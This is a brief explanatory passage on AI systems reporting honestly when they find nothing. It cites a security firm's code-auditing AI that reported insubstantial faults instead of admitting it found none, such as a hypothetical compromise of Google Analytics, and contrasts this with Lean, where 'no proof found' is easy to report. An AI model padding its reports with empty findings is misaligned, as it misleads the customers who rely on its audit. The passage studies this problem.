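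Agents that look for faults in code have the same difficulty when there are none. In a reply to Greenblatt, the head of a security company wrote that when its AI found no real problem in a customer's code, it tended to report problems with no substance. For example, it warned that a page could become unsafe if someone broke into Google Analytics, an outside service the page used. This was true, but it wasn't a fault in the customer's code.

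Lean makes it much easier for a system to report honestly that it has no solution. If Lean has accepted no proof when the budget runs out, the system can report this without judging its own work. For a proof in prose, as for the research papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the system has to judge for itself that its best attempt isn't good enough, and it needs a way to submit that judgement as its answer.
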